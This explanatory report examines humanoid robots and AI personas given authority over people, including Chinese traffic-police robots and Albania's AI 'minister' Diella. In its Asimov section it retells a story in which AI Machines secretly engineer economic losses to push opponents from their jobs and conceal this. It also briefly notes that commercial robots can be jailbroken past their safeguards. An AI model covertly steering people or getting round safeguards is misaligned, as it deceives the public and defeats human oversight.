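# Humanoid Robots with AI Personalities in Authority over People: Design, Oversight and Accountability

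## What would it mean for a robot to manage people?

A robot manages people when its job is to direct, supervise or govern them, for example by telling them where to go, checking what they do or deciding what they may have. This report covers robots that do this job, have a roughly human shape and are run by an AI system, and whose makers present them as characters with a name and a manner. No robot is known to have held binding power over a population, but parts of the idea exist. Traffic robots in the Chinese city of Hangzhou warn pedestrians, Albania has given a minister's title to an AI character named Diella, and researchers have put robots in charge of volunteers to see whether they obey.

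These cases are easily mistaken for early stages of the same thing, partly because of the words used to describe them. A robot can be "autonomous" without being in charge of anyone, and it can have a uniform and a firm voice without being an official.

### The machine and its character

ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some degree of autonomy that travels, handles things or positions them. Humanoid robots are harder to define. A later draft of ISO's vocabulary (2025) describes a humanoid as a robot with body, head and limbs that looks and moves like a human. A note to the entry includes travelling on the lower limbs as part of moving, which on a strict reading excludes wheeled robots. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) define the term more loosely in *Humanoid Factors*. Their full humanoid walks on two legs and has dexterous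 hands, but they also class wheeled machines and fixed upper bodies as variants, and they do not require a realistic face. They care more that people can read the robot's posture, gaze and way of approaching. The looser definition suits the question of authority better, since a pedestrian facing a robot with a head, a torso and a raised arm has little reason to care whether it has legs or wheels.

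A social robot is built to deal with people through speech, gesture and other social signals. Henschel, Laban and Cross (2021) point out in *What Makes a Robot Social?* that researchers have no agreed definition, but they cite a review that found some common ground: a physical body, at least some autonomy, and dealings with people that onlookers see as social. The category only partly overlaps with humanoids. Paro, a cuddly robot shaped like a baby harp seal, is social but not humanoid, while a humanoid that stacks crates in an empty warehouse is not social.

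Embodied AI is the broadest of these terms. It covers any AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a body. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026) describes it to non-specialists as AI that can do something physical. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) admit in *Embodied AI* that the label is partly marketing, meant to set recent products apart from traditional robotics. But they also think something has changed, and they credit much of the change to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and to related models that also handle images.

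A robot's persona comes from those models. A persona is the designed character of an AI system: its name, voice, manner and stated values. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a chatbot's persona results from a series of design choices, including the selection of training data, later fine-tuning, the standing instructions developers write for the model, and decisions about what users see. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, treat the familiar AI assistant as something like a character in a story. On their account, a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training draws out and refines one of them.

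So somebody chose the talking robot's personality, and the same body could have a different one next week. The personality can also mislead people. Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* that robots may claim abilities they do not have when developers leave prompts underspecified. The problem is worse when a robot has authority over people, because a persona written as an officer can suggest a right to command that nobody has granted.

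### Power, influence and authority

Whether anyone has granted such a right is a question about authority, which is easy to confuse with power and influence. *Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hou, Cheon and Jung, 2024) surveys how research on human-robot interaction has handled these ideas and collects the competing definitions from social psychology.

An early definition equates power with influence, so one person has power over another when they change what the other does. A second defines power as the capacity to influence, whether or not anyone uses it. A third, now dominant in social psychology, defines power as control over outcomes or resources that the other person values.

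The third definition, power as control over outcomes, gained support because it avoids a problem with defining power as the ability to influence someone. Under that definition, if the target decides not to be influenced, the other person no longer has power over her, so there is nothing for her to resist. Under the third definition, an official who can stop a benefit payment still has power over a claimant who refuses to be intimidated by the threat.

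Hou and colleagues prefer the capacity definition of power for robots to the outcome definition, because the outcome definition raises the question of what a robot values. A robot might control many things that people want while people control nothing that it wants, in which case only the robot could have power over the other. This is a fair objection to a general theory of humans and robots, but it matters less for decisions about benefits, entry or punishment, where the question is who controls the outcome for the person affected. Hou and colleagues also stress that people can dictate a robot's behaviour outright, which they can rarely do to one another.

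In this usage, power is control over outcomes people value, and influence is an actual change in behaviour. Authority is narrower than power. Hou and colleagues cite a sociological definition of it as "accepted power" and treat it as legitimate power, conferred by a social structure, that people follow because they accept the holder's right to direct them. A mugger has power and usually influence, but no authority. A park warden whom every cyclist ignores has authority but no influence. A likeable café robot that persuades customers to buy a second cake has only influence.

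Psychologists' standard list of the sources of power, developed by John French and Bertram Raven, has five entries: rewards, punishments, legitimate position, expertise, and personal appeal, which they called referent power. A well-designed persona can make a robot likeable or make it seem expert, but a legitimate position has to come from an employer, an agency or a law.

It can also be unclear whose authority a robot exercises. Max Weber's classic definition of power involves an actor carrying out his own will despite resistance. Hou and colleagues note that a robot may have no will of its own, so the will might belong to its designers, its engineers or its owner. In most present-day cases, the robot's authority seems to be borrowed. In April 2020, Henschel and colleagues write, a humanoid robot named Pepper stood at the checkout of a German supermarket and reminded shoppers of the new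 hygiene rules. Any authority the reminder had came from the shop and the rules, and a printed sign could have had just as much.

### Five degrees of authority

A robot can have more or less authority over people. For example, the managers of a benefits office might put a humanoid robot in the lobby and give it a little more to do each year.

| Degree of authority | What the robot may do | At the benefits office |
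|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give people facts that they can use or ignore | It tells a claimant which form to fill in |
| Monitor | Watch people and record or report what they do | It logs who missed an appointment and passes the list to staff |
| Instruct | Tell people what to do and expect them to do it | It sends a claimant to another queue |
| Decide about a person | Settle a matter in a way that binds someone | It turns down a claim for housing support |
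| Enforce | Make a rule or decision stick against someone's will | It blocks the door to a claimant whom the office has banned |

Informing people barely counts as authority, but it belongs on the scale because a robot can begin to gain authority this way. Hou and colleagues cite a review of human-robot teams which found that researchers often put robots in a leading position when they expect the robots to provide information. A claimant who does not know the rules, for example, will probably treat "you need the blue form" as an order.

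Monitoring is less noticeable because the claimant receives no order, but the log may count against her months later. The robot's power over her increases most when it goes from instructing to deciding. If it sends her to the wrong queue, she can ignore it or find a human and argue, but if it turns down her claim, she doesn't get the money and has to appeal to contest the decision.

A machine can skip steps. For example, a locked turnstile only enforces a rule, and a scoring program can make decisions about thousands of people without communicating with any of them.

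Most research on robots in charge covers the lower steps, so evidence about robots is thinnest at the steps where a mistake would harm a person most. The high-ranking roles that Hou and colleagues found in the literature include a museum robot that informs people by giving directions, an evaluator that monitors them, a coach and an evacuation guide that instruct them, and an arbitrator that comes close to deciding. None of the roles they list is an enforcer. Most robots in the studies they reviewed rank below the people around them, as servants, assistants or pupils.

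### Autonomy is a separate scale

ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. This definition does not cover what a machine may do to people.

A robot's autonomy does not determine its power over people. A cleaning robot can work through an office building from midnight to six, navigating around chairs and recharging itself, without having authority over anyone. A heavy machine that a guard steers remotely (teleoperation) has almost no autonomy, but it can block a doorway and keep someone out. ISO classes a purely teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot, but such a classification would make no difference to the person kept out.

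An old computer with no robot body and almost no ability to perceive or plan can still decide whether each person on a payroll gets paid. It only has to apply one rule, that anyone who hasn't submitted a form by Friday isn't paid on Monday.

Academic vocabulary may be part of the reason people confuse a robot's autonomy with its power over others. Hou and colleagues describe a distinction in psychology between social power, which is control over valued resources, and personal power, which some psychologists treat as equivalent to autonomy. Because both are called power, a gain in autonomy can look like a gain in power over others. When a company announces that its patrol robot is fully autonomous, the public learns how many staff it takes to run, but not whether it may detain anyone, which depends on the law and the client's instructions.

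The scales are separate, but they affect each other. Hou and colleagues list an experiment with a robotic drawer that opened on its own initiative. When it acted too proactively, it could lower people's sense of their own standing relative to the robot, even though it had no authority over anyone. In another study, people preferred to control when a robot helped them, while in a third they were content to cede control to a highly effective robot. So a robot's autonomy can feel like authority to the people it affects. Autonomy also affects who can catch a bad decision, which is why engineers have drawn up formal scales of autonomy and why supervisors have reason to care about them.

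### Asimov's mayor and Asimov's Machines

The word "robot" comes from a 1920 play by Karel Čapek, in which artificial workers serve as factory slaves and then rebel. The idea of a robot governing with public consent came later, and two short stories by Isaac Asimov contain most of the arguments people still have about it.

In Asimov's story "Evidence" (1946), a lawyer named Stephen Byerley runs for mayor, and a political opponent claims publicly that he is a robot. Byerley refuses an X-ray, citing his right to privacy. Asimov's robots obey a First Law that forbids them to harm a human being. When a heckler at a rally dares Byerley to hit him, Byerley does, which seems to prove he is human, and he wins the election. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin later points out that a robot could have hit the heckler without breaking the First Law if the heckler was also a robot, and the story never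 reveals whether Byerley is one. Calvin thinks a robot would make the best possible civil executive, because the Laws of Robotics would make it incapable of tyranny or corruption.

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Byerley is now World Co-ordinator, and vast calculators called the Machines, which have no humanoid bodies, run the economy of each region. Small things have started to go wrong, and Byerley suspects a political society of disobeying the Machines, which cannot enforce their recommendations. Calvin thinks instead that the Machines treat disobedience as data and correct for it in advance. On her theory, they are arranging minor economic losses that push their opponents out of important jobs, and they keep this secret because knowing it would make people unhappy.

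The two stories describe different arrangements. If Byerley is a robot, he has a body, a persona and an office, and his authority rests on votes from people who believed he was human. The Machines have no body or office, but they have power in the outcome sense, and hardly anyone notices their enormous influence. People had agreed to let the Machines direct the economy, but nobody had agreed to let them choose who keeps his job.

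Calvin's case for a robot mayor depends almost entirely on the First Law, and real robots have nothing as dependable. Perlo and colleagues report that users can jailbreak commercially available robots, meaning they can talk them into bypassing their safeguards, a weakness the robots inherited from their language models.

### What a body adds to software

The Machines are closer to present practice. Software already sorts and scores people on a large scale, and it doesn't need a humanoid body to do so. The US Department of Homeland Security ran a program called ATLAS over more than 16.5 million records of naturalised Americans and flagged about 124,000 of them for officers to review by hand. The sociologist A. Aneesh developed the term algocracy in 2006 for this general trend towards rule in which algorithms make or strongly shape the decisions that bind people.

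A body gives a machine a presence that a letter from an agency lacks. Liu and colleagues argue that human-like looks and movement lead people to expect a machine to respond as a person would, and to credit it with intentions, understanding and social skill, often more than it has.

Because a robot is physically present, it can speak to someone at the moment she steps off the kerb or joins the wrong queue, and it can reply when she responds. A chatbot can talk only to people who have opened it.

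Perlo and colleagues point out that embodied systems can also hit, cut and bump into people, on purpose or by accident. Their example is a humanoid peacekeeper that discriminates by skin colour and injures an innocent passer-by. Biased software can do terrible damage to a person's life, but an agency can at least restore a payment it wrongly stopped, whereas a physical injury is immediate and may be permanent. A mobile robot also carries its sensors with it, so unlike a fixed camera, it can follow a person from room to room.

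A body does not give a system any better claim to be obeyed. A robot in the lobby works from the same records as the software in the back office, so it will repeat any errors in them. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that many of the risks they list, including bias and invented facts, are extensions of risks that software without a body already poses. A body does not extend a system's reach either. A payment program can cut off everyone on a register overnight, while a robot at the door deals only with the people who are there.

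## Which robots already direct members of the public?

Humanoid robots already direct people at road junctions in several Chinese cities. They wear police-style uniforms and warn cyclists and pedestrians who break the rules. The best-documented group is in Hangzhou, where 15 robots went on duty on 1 May 2026.

### Hangzhou's traffic robots

The Hangzhou robot, the T2, is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and moves on four wheels. The local company SUPCON Information developed it, and at least one IT officer from the city's traffic police worked on the project. According to People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), the designers based its appearance on the uniform of Hangzhou's traffic police and gave it a black cap and a reflective vest.

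Traffic robots in China use cameras and radar to monitor the road, check what they detect against a short list of offences, and speak to offenders. The offences listed in AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters story, include riding without a helmet, carrying a passenger on an e-bike, going past the stop line and crossing against the signal. A People's Daily reporter heard one robot tell "the gentleman in black" that he was past the line and ask him to reverse, which he did. If someone ignores three reminders, the system saves the evidence and sends it to a warning centre run by the city's traffic police.

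The T2 also performs eight standard police gestures, such as stop and turn left, in time with the traffic lights, so its gestures repeat the signals already shown by the lights. Nothing in SUPCON's account suggests that it can override them, as a human officer can by waving an ambulance through a red light.

Pedestrians can ask the robot for directions by voice or touchscreen, and a large language model produces the answers. An emergency function connects users to the local police.

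Cao Hui, who runs SUPCON's centre for unmanned systems, told Reuters that the robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and move between pre-set positions without remote control. The traffic police still monitor and dispatch them through a central platform.

A T2 cannot arrest anyone, and no published account describes one issuing a fine. Those powers stay with the police. Cao says the aim is to replace punishment after an offence with a timely reminder. This fairly describes the first three warnings, but after the third, the robot supplies evidence to people who can punish the offender.

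### What the Hangzhou figures show

The robots gave 11,897 warnings in their first three days, according to a local newspaper cited in *Could ‘robo-cops’ replace some traffic police roles in China?* (Kok, 2026). The newspaper's rate of one warning every minute and 43 seconds must be an average for each robot while on duty. At that rate, each of the 15 robots would have worked about seven and a half hours a day, which is consistent with the daily limit of eight to nine hours that Kok gives.

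In late June, People's Daily Online reported more than 25,000 warnings in 647.7 hours of service. That is about 43 hours per robot, or roughly five days' work, so the total probably dates from the May holiday. By August, SUPCON claimed more than 170,000 warnings. If all 15 robots worked every day until the Reuters story appeared, each gave about 100 warnings a day, compared with 264 a day at the start. Riders may have started to behave better, but the holiday crowds had also left, and SUPCON's figures do not show how many days each robot worked.

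SUPCON says its software recognises violations with more than 95% accuracy, though Cao concedes that strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the cameras and radar. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counted. If it means that 95% of warnings were correct, up to 8,500 of the 170,000 went to people who had done nothing wrong. It could also mean that the software classifies 95% of riders correctly, which would be much less impressive. If 1,000 riders passed and 50 of them had no helmet, software that is right about 95% of each group would warn 47 or 48 of the 50 offenders and 47 or 48 of the 950 people wearing helmets, so about half of its warnings would be wrong. A wrongly warned rider suffers very little harm from a reminder, but could suffer more from having a file at the police warning centre.

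The robots are said to have helped cut monthly cases of riding without a helmet and crossing the stop line by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify the figures, and Hangzhou's traffic police did not answer its questions about them.

Even if offences did fall, we can't tell how much of the fall the robots caused. SUPCON gives no figures for similar junctions without robots, where offences may have fallen too. If the starting month was May, it included a national holiday with unusual crowds, which may have raised the starting figure. If the police chose junctions where offences had recently been unusually high, the number would probably have dropped anyway.

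Novelty may also explain part of the fall, and that effect could fade within months. In both Wuhu and Shenzhen, reporters saw pedestrians stop to photograph the local traffic robot, and a rider staring at a robot is likely to notice the stop line in front of it.

Riders who obey a traffic robot may be responding to a human officer nearby. Chen Sanchuan, the deputy head of a Hangzhou traffic squadron, told the local newspaper that people accept the robots' reminders more readily and that the results are better than with human officers. His impression deserves some weight because he works alongside the robots, but when People's Daily visited, he was directing traffic himself on the other side of the same junction.

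A better study would not be hard to design. In August SUPCON had nearly 50 robots in about eight cities and expected to have almost 200 by the end of the year. The police could list the junctions due to receive a robot, draw lots to decide which get one first, and compare those with the junctions still waiting. Fixed cameras at every junction would count offences per thousand riders, starting a month before the first robot arrives and continuing for at least six months, by which time few people would still be taking photographs. The number of human officers nearby would have to stay the same throughout.

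Some junctions should get a plain pole with the same cameras, software and recorded voice as the robot. If people complied with the pole as often as with the robot, the humanoid body and uniform would not be increasing compliance.

### Wuhu and Shenzhen

Wuhu, in Anhui province, had a similar robot on the road by January 2026. It stands on a traffic island in a police uniform and a white cap, with a badge that reads "Intelligent Police Unit R001". Xinhua's *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities* (2026) describes the robot telling a cyclist riding among the cars to use the cycle lane. Like the T2, it gestures in time with the lights and detects offences by itself. It can also detect illegal parking and travel to a new post on command. A Wuhu traffic officer called it a colleague that assists the police, which suggests that human officers have kept the power to punish.

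The head of AiMOGA, which makes the robot, told Xinhua that robots improve quickly only when companies put them into real situations and collect data. So the cyclist in Wuhu who received a police warning was also helping to test a product.

Shenzhen has tried more kinds of police robot than either of the other two cities. In March 2026 a humanoid was directing vehicles at a junction in its Longgang district with no human traffic police on site, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026). When it detects an offence, it whistles, then gestures to correct the offender. By August another humanoid was at work in Futian district, as shown in photographs in Xinhua's *Humanoid robots deployed in wide range of applications in south China's Shenzhen* (2026).

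The Longgang authorities also plan to use robots at drink-driving checks and accident scenes, and to collect evidence of traffic violations. These jobs are more serious than reminding people about helmets, because a driver who fails an alcohol test can lose their licence. The robots would assist with the checks, so presumably an officer would still decide what happens to the driver.

Shenzhen's humanoid foot patrols are less intimidating than they look. EyeShenzhen's *Robot joins police for routine patrol* (2025) reports that a humanoid in police gear walked beside an officer outside a shopping mall in February 2025. It was 1.38 metres tall, about the height of a nine-year-old. Its successor, the T800, joined special police on patrol in April 2026. Liu's *Shenzhen's upgraded humanoid patrol robot hits the streets* says the T800 is 1.73 metres tall and can run and perform spinning kicks. No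 report describes a T800 using force on a member of the public.

In September 2026 the Bantian area of Shenzhen opened what news outlets called a robotic police station, with humanoids, wheeled robots, robot dogs, drones and driverless patrol cars. NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* lists their tasks, including receiving emergency alerts, helping to find missing people and detecting suspicious behaviour. The authorities say the machines assist officers and do not replace them.

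Detecting suspicious behaviour is the most worrying task because it is harder to verify than whether a rider is wearing a helmet. Whether a man standing near a shop counts as suspicious depends on who wrote the criteria, which the coverage does not give. Human operators at a control centre watch video from the robots and can give commands, according to Dnes.bg's *Роботи полицаи патрулират по улици в Китай*. The Ukrainian outlet Fraza noted in *Роботи-поліцейські почали патрулювати вулиці Шеньчженя* that nothing in the available information indicates that the robots have the power to detain people or use force by themselves. Most of this coverage is second-hand and some relies on social media posts, so it is better evidence that the station exists than that its software works.

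### The border project at Fangchenggang

The most ambitious plan is at Fangchenggang, a port city next to Vietnam. In November 2025 the Shenzhen company UBTech Robotics announced a 264 million yuan contract (about $37 million) to supply humanoids for a trial there. The buyer was a robot testing centre, not the border police. According to AFP's *Humanoid Robots To Trial Guiding Crowds At Chinese Border Crossings*, the robots could guide travellers and manage crowds, and the project would also test them in logistics and factory patrols. UBTech did not say whether AI or remote operators would control them. Despite its headline, Vozpópuli's *China spends $37 million on robotic soldiers to patrol its border* (2026) lists much the same civilian tasks.

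It is unclear how much of this has happened. UBTech planned to start deliveries in December 2025. Wojciechowska's *Chińskie granice pod kontrolą robotów humanoidalnych. Czy Walker S2 zrewolucjonizuje odprawy?* (July 2026) reported that the company's Walker S2 robots had entered service at a busy crossing. Sözcü's *40 milyon doları ülke sınırına yatırdılar* reported that the first robots were arriving at transit centres, where their jobs would include steering travellers into queues and answering questions about customs forms. Both accounts, one Polish and one Turkish, are second-hand and closely resemble the original plan.

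The best first-hand evidence comes from a Xinhua photographer who visited two sites in Fangchenggang on 17 October: the city's humanoid data collection and testing centre, which is apparently the buyer, and a related education site. The pictures in Xinhua's *中国広西・防城港市、ＡＩ産業の革新的発展を推進* (2026) show staff collecting data from humanoids, and robots that dance, carry objects, change their own batteries and shake hands with a child. None of them shows a border crossing. Some robots may still be working at the border, but Xinhua documented only training and demonstration.

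At a similar centre in Liuzhou, in the same region, 120 humanoids practise factory work with human trainers. One of them spends its time picking up a small screw with two fingers. A trainer explains in People's Daily Online's *Robot 'interns' hit the factory floor in S China's Guangxi* that the robot has no built-in understanding of "pick up" or "put down" and needs to learn everything step by step. UBTech said in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a profile by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. That comparison is about industrial work, and pointing travellers to a queue may be easier, but a robot at this stage is a long way from being able to run a border crossing.

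A much simpler robot has been doing border work at Erenhot, on the Mongolian frontier. It weighs about 6.5 kilograms and clings to the outside of a railway carriage with electromagnets. A border police officer, Zhang Junwang, built it from parts he bought online so that six of his colleagues would no longer have to escort each international train for five kilometres in temperatures of minus 20 or 30 degrees. It sends live video to officers, who can speak through it remotely. By December 2026 it had accompanied more than 500 trains, according to 正北方网's *国门“战友”上线！一台智能监护机器人，解锁列车执勤新模式* (2026). The robot has no face or personality, and any order a passenger hears from it comes from a police officer.

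### How much the robots do by themselves

*Embodied AI: China's ambitious path to transform its robotics industry* (2026), a report by the think tank MERICS, describes corporate demonstrations in which humanoids dance and kickbox as still mostly pre-programmed or teleoperated. Kok's Straits Times article cites MERICS as saying this of China's humanoids in general, but the report's claim doesn't establish that the traffic robots work this way. MERICS judges more broadly that Chinese humanoids mostly do limited tasks in trials at particular sites and are far from being able to perceive the world and respond to it in real time.

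The Hangzhou robots largely fit that judgement. Their gestures come from a stored library, and they drive between positions that people chose in advance. But if SUPCON's account is right, nobody steers them, and their software identifies offenders without human confirmation. The same robot can therefore be "autonomous" in one part of its job and "pre-programmed" in another. UBTech did not make clear how autonomous the Walker S2s at Fangchenggang are.

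Either way, the rider at the stop line hears the same instruction, with the same police force behind it.

### Outside China

Robots have also performed police duties outside China. In 2017, Dubai's police introduced a wheeled humanoid with a touchscreen on its chest that people could use to report a crime or pay a fine. Human officers or other systems had already imposed the fines it collected.

Singapore's better-known trial used non-humanoid robots, without a T2's arms or police cap, for nearly the same job. In September 2021 HTX, the government's technology agency for public security, sent two wheeled robots named Xavier around Toa Payoh, a busy housing district, for three weeks. They looked for people smoking where it was forbidden, hawking illegally, parking bicycles badly or gathering in groups larger than the pandemic rules allowed. When a robot detected one of these, it alerted a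 command centre and could display a message to the people concerned. Human officers decided whether to do anything more.

Chinese companies would like to export the humanoid version. An AiMOGA executive told Reuters there could be demand in the Middle East and Southeast Asia, where heat and rain make traffic duty miserable. But he expected police robots to be harder to export than cars, because they have to work with local police computer systems, be certified and comply with data-protection rules.

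### How much authority they have

On the five-step scale of inform, monitor, instruct, decide and enforce, none of these robots gets beyond the third step.

| Robot | Highest degree reported | Who can fine or arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, T2 | Instruct | City traffic police |
| Wuhu, R001 | Instruct | City traffic police |
| Shenzhen, traffic robots in Longgang and Futian | Instruct | Traffic police, who were not on site in Longgang |
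| Shenzhen, foot patrols | Monitor | The officers walking with the robot |
| Shenzhen, Bantian station | Monitor | City police |
| Fangchenggang, Walker S2 | None confirmed; instruct, if the plan goes ahead | Border and customs officers |
| Erenhot, train robot | Monitor | Border police, who can speak through it |
| Dubai, 2017 humanoid | Inform | City police |
| Singapore, Xavier | Monitor, with some written instructions | Human officers |

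The T2 comes closest to the fourth step, deciding about a person, because it sends a file to the warning centre after someone ignores three reminders. If officers there approve whatever arrives, rather than watching the video and forming their own view, the software at the junction is in effect making the decision, although the law and the table would still list the police. The same would apply in Longgang once robots there start collecting evidence. SUPCON and the Hangzhou police have published counts of warnings, but not how many files the centre received, how many led to a penalty or how many an officer rejected.

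## Has an AI character ever held office?

Diella, an AI character depicted as an animated woman in Albanian folk costume, has the title of minister, but no AI character is known to have held a minister's powers. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a member of his cabinet responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services from private companies.

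Diella appears only on screens, but it is relevant to humanoid robots because it is the clearest case of a persona given a public office. The traffic robots in Hangzhou copy a police uniform, while Diella has a name, a face, a voice, declared values and its own entry on the website of Albania's Council of Ministers.

A title doesn't always reflect the job or legal power behind it. The chancellor of a university may do little except hand out degrees, while a junior tax clerk can send someone a penalty notice. Diella and the robots that other governments and companies have honoured with titles are like the chancellor, in that their titles are grander than their duties or legal powers.

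### From help desk to cabinet

Diella began as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for state documents and services. It went live on 12 or 19 January 2025 (government accounts differ). The National Agency for Information Society, known by its Albanian initials AKSHI, built it with Microsoft's help, using OpenAI's language models. The actor Anila Bisha provided its face and voice.

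By September the assistant had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to the Council of Ministers' page quoted in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The seal overstates the assistant's role, because the older e-Albania system behind it still produced the documents.

On 11 September 2025 Rama announced the promotion. Reuters (2025) reported that Diella would "manage and award all public tenders", and Rama promised a country where tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Procurement had long produced scandals in Albania, which hopes to join the European Union by 2030. Rama likes to call Albania a country of cousins, where personal connections make fair dealing difficult. Software is attractive in that setting because it has no relatives or friends to favour.

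The official decrees were worded more cautiously than the announcement. President Bajram Begaj issued one appointing Rama and another appointing the ministers. Both made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" called Diella, and a court later decided a case on the basis of this wording.

Diella first appeared in parliament on 18 September, in a recorded speech that Rama played on two large screens. He had to use his own speaking time for it because the decree put Diella among his responsibilities, Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports. In the recording, Diella said that it had been hurt by critics calling it unconstitutional and that it had no personal ambitions or interests. Opposition members protested, and the session ended after 25 minutes with 82 votes for the new government and no debate.

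### What Diella was supposed to do

Rama has described Diella's job both as awarding every public tender and as something much more limited. *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper El País, quotes him as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, which would process data and give fast answers.

AKSHI's plans were closer to the modest version. According to DESIblitz, a British online magazine, the agency meant Diella to help procurement officials draft contract terms, set the criteria for who may bid, fix a maximum price and check bidders' documents. A human expert would approve each recommendation. Enio Kaso, AKSHI's director of AI, said the system logged everything.

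Even this limited role could matter a great deal, because the terms of a contract can decide who wins before anyone bids. Suppose a town wants a school roof repaired and requires bidders to have repaired ten school roofs in the past three years. If only one local firm has done so, it has effectively won. A corrupt official can write such a rule on purpose, and software that drafted fair criteria would remove that opportunity. But the official who approves the draft could also change it, so the benefit would depend on whether someone independent reads the logs.

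Procurement also set Diella apart from earlier political avatars. Software had stood as a candidate and sat as a councillor before, but AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* points out that those characters proposed policies or tracked what voters wanted. Software that helped to choose between bids would affect who gets public money. Even if an official signed the decision, the software would come close to the fourth degree of authority, deciding about a person.

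### What Diella did

In September 2026, a year after the announcement, Reida Kashta, the head of Albania's procurement agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the Diella project was "still in development". Her comments appear in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, a story by the Spanish news agency EFE in the Uruguayan newspaper El País. Officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications, which describe what the software should do, so the procurement system may not have existed yet.

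Meanwhile, Diella kept helping people use e-Albania, which is useful work. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times report from January 2026, explains that online applications replaced a system in which people bribed officials to get documents or appointments quickly. The website deserves most of the credit, and it would do the same job if its assistant were not a minister.

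In a government video of 17 November 2026, transcribed in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the character introduces version 4.0 of the assistant. Users now describe what they need in ordinary language, and the software finds the right service, opens it and helps them through to the finished document. The video gives totals of more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents since January 2025, and a rate of 20,000 interactions a day. One person struggling with a form may account for a dozen interactions, so these counts don't show how many people used the assistant.

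Version 4.0 has more autonomy than its predecessors because it carries out steps that users once did themselves, but its authority has not grown. It can guide an applicant through a request for a birth certificate, though nothing in the published accounts suggests that it can refuse the request.

The same video was meant to promote a reform of public procurement, and it describes procurement as a task still ahead. Diella's job in procurement, which in September 2025 was to award the contracts, is now to "contribute" to a transformation.

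Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told the Spanish newspaper El País in February 2026 that it was too early to assess Diella properly. That was reasonable at the time, but by the autumn there was still no procurement work to assess.

### The corruption case against its makers

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, known as SPAK, announced the house arrest of AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi. Prosecutors allege that the agency's leaders took bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. The investigation also covers several businessmen and a deputy police chief in Tirana suspected of protecting the network. By September 2026 the authorities had frozen more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

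The accusations concern people at the agency, and the EFE story in the Uruguayan El País says there is no sign that anyone used Diella's platform to commit the alleged offences. Some outlets nevertheless presented Diella itself as corrupt. BB.lv's *Albania's Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence Suspected of Bribery* (2025) describes a defence lawyer arguing that his client has no body and so cannot spend money on expensive watches, but the article reads like satire republished as news.

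Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, makes a different accusation, that Diella was a smokescreen for a scheme to divert funds. EFE's finding does not refute this, because a smokescreen can work without anyone tampering with the software. But the accusation concerns why the government created the minister, and evidence that AKSHI's leaders rigged tenders would not show what Rama intended.

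The case weakens the argument for Diella more than it discredits the software. Prosecutors are also looking into an allegation that the group kidnapped and intimidated a technology businessman, Gerond Meçe, to make him withdraw from a tender. Even a perfectly impartial evaluator could not have corrected for that, because it can compare only the bids it receives. If a gang has frightened off the best bidder, the second-best bid will win even when the evaluation is fair.

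When procurement officials lose discretion, it passes to whoever in the state writes the evaluation software's instructions, chooses its data and decides when to update it. In Diella's case that was AKSHI. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, warned that AI in a system without integrity could become a black box that centralises power. She has a political interest in saying so, but the arrests at AKSHI make her warning hard to dismiss.

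Rama's publicity for Diella touched on the same problem, perhaps by accident. One reply to critics in parliament described Diella's loyalty as "mathematical". In October 2025, after showing the character to a conference in Berlin, Rama joked that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father". The joke was closer to the truth than the claim of mathematical loyalty, since a government agency ran the software.

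### The actor's lawsuit

Anila Bisha had agreed to be the face and voice of Diella as a website assistant. In February 2026 she sued over its promotion to minister, filing a claim at the Administrative Court in Tirana against the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, the state-owned company Apel, and Rama. She asked the court to suspend Diella as a minister until the final ruling.

Bisha accepts that her contract allowed AKSHI to use her image on e-Albania. She objects that the contract did not cover a political role and that nobody asked her about one, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The government's media agency called the lawsuit meaningless but said it welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court. Diella was still appearing in government videos as a minister nine months later.

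The dispute shows how easily a government can give a persona a new job. A human clerk who became a minister would have to accept the post, and colleagues would notice the change. Diella kept the same face, voice and costume after joining the cabinet, so people using e-Albania in October 2025 saw the same smiling woman as in August. The one person whose identity was part of the character had no say in the change, if her account is right.

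### What the Constitutional Court decided

In the largest legal challenge, 39 members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella in the two presidential decrees. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministerial post and had given the prime minister responsibilities that appear in neither the constitution nor any law.

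The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its full reasons on 9 November. The decrees stayed in force, but the court never ruled that they were constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* states. The judges considered three possible grounds for hearing the case and found that none applied.

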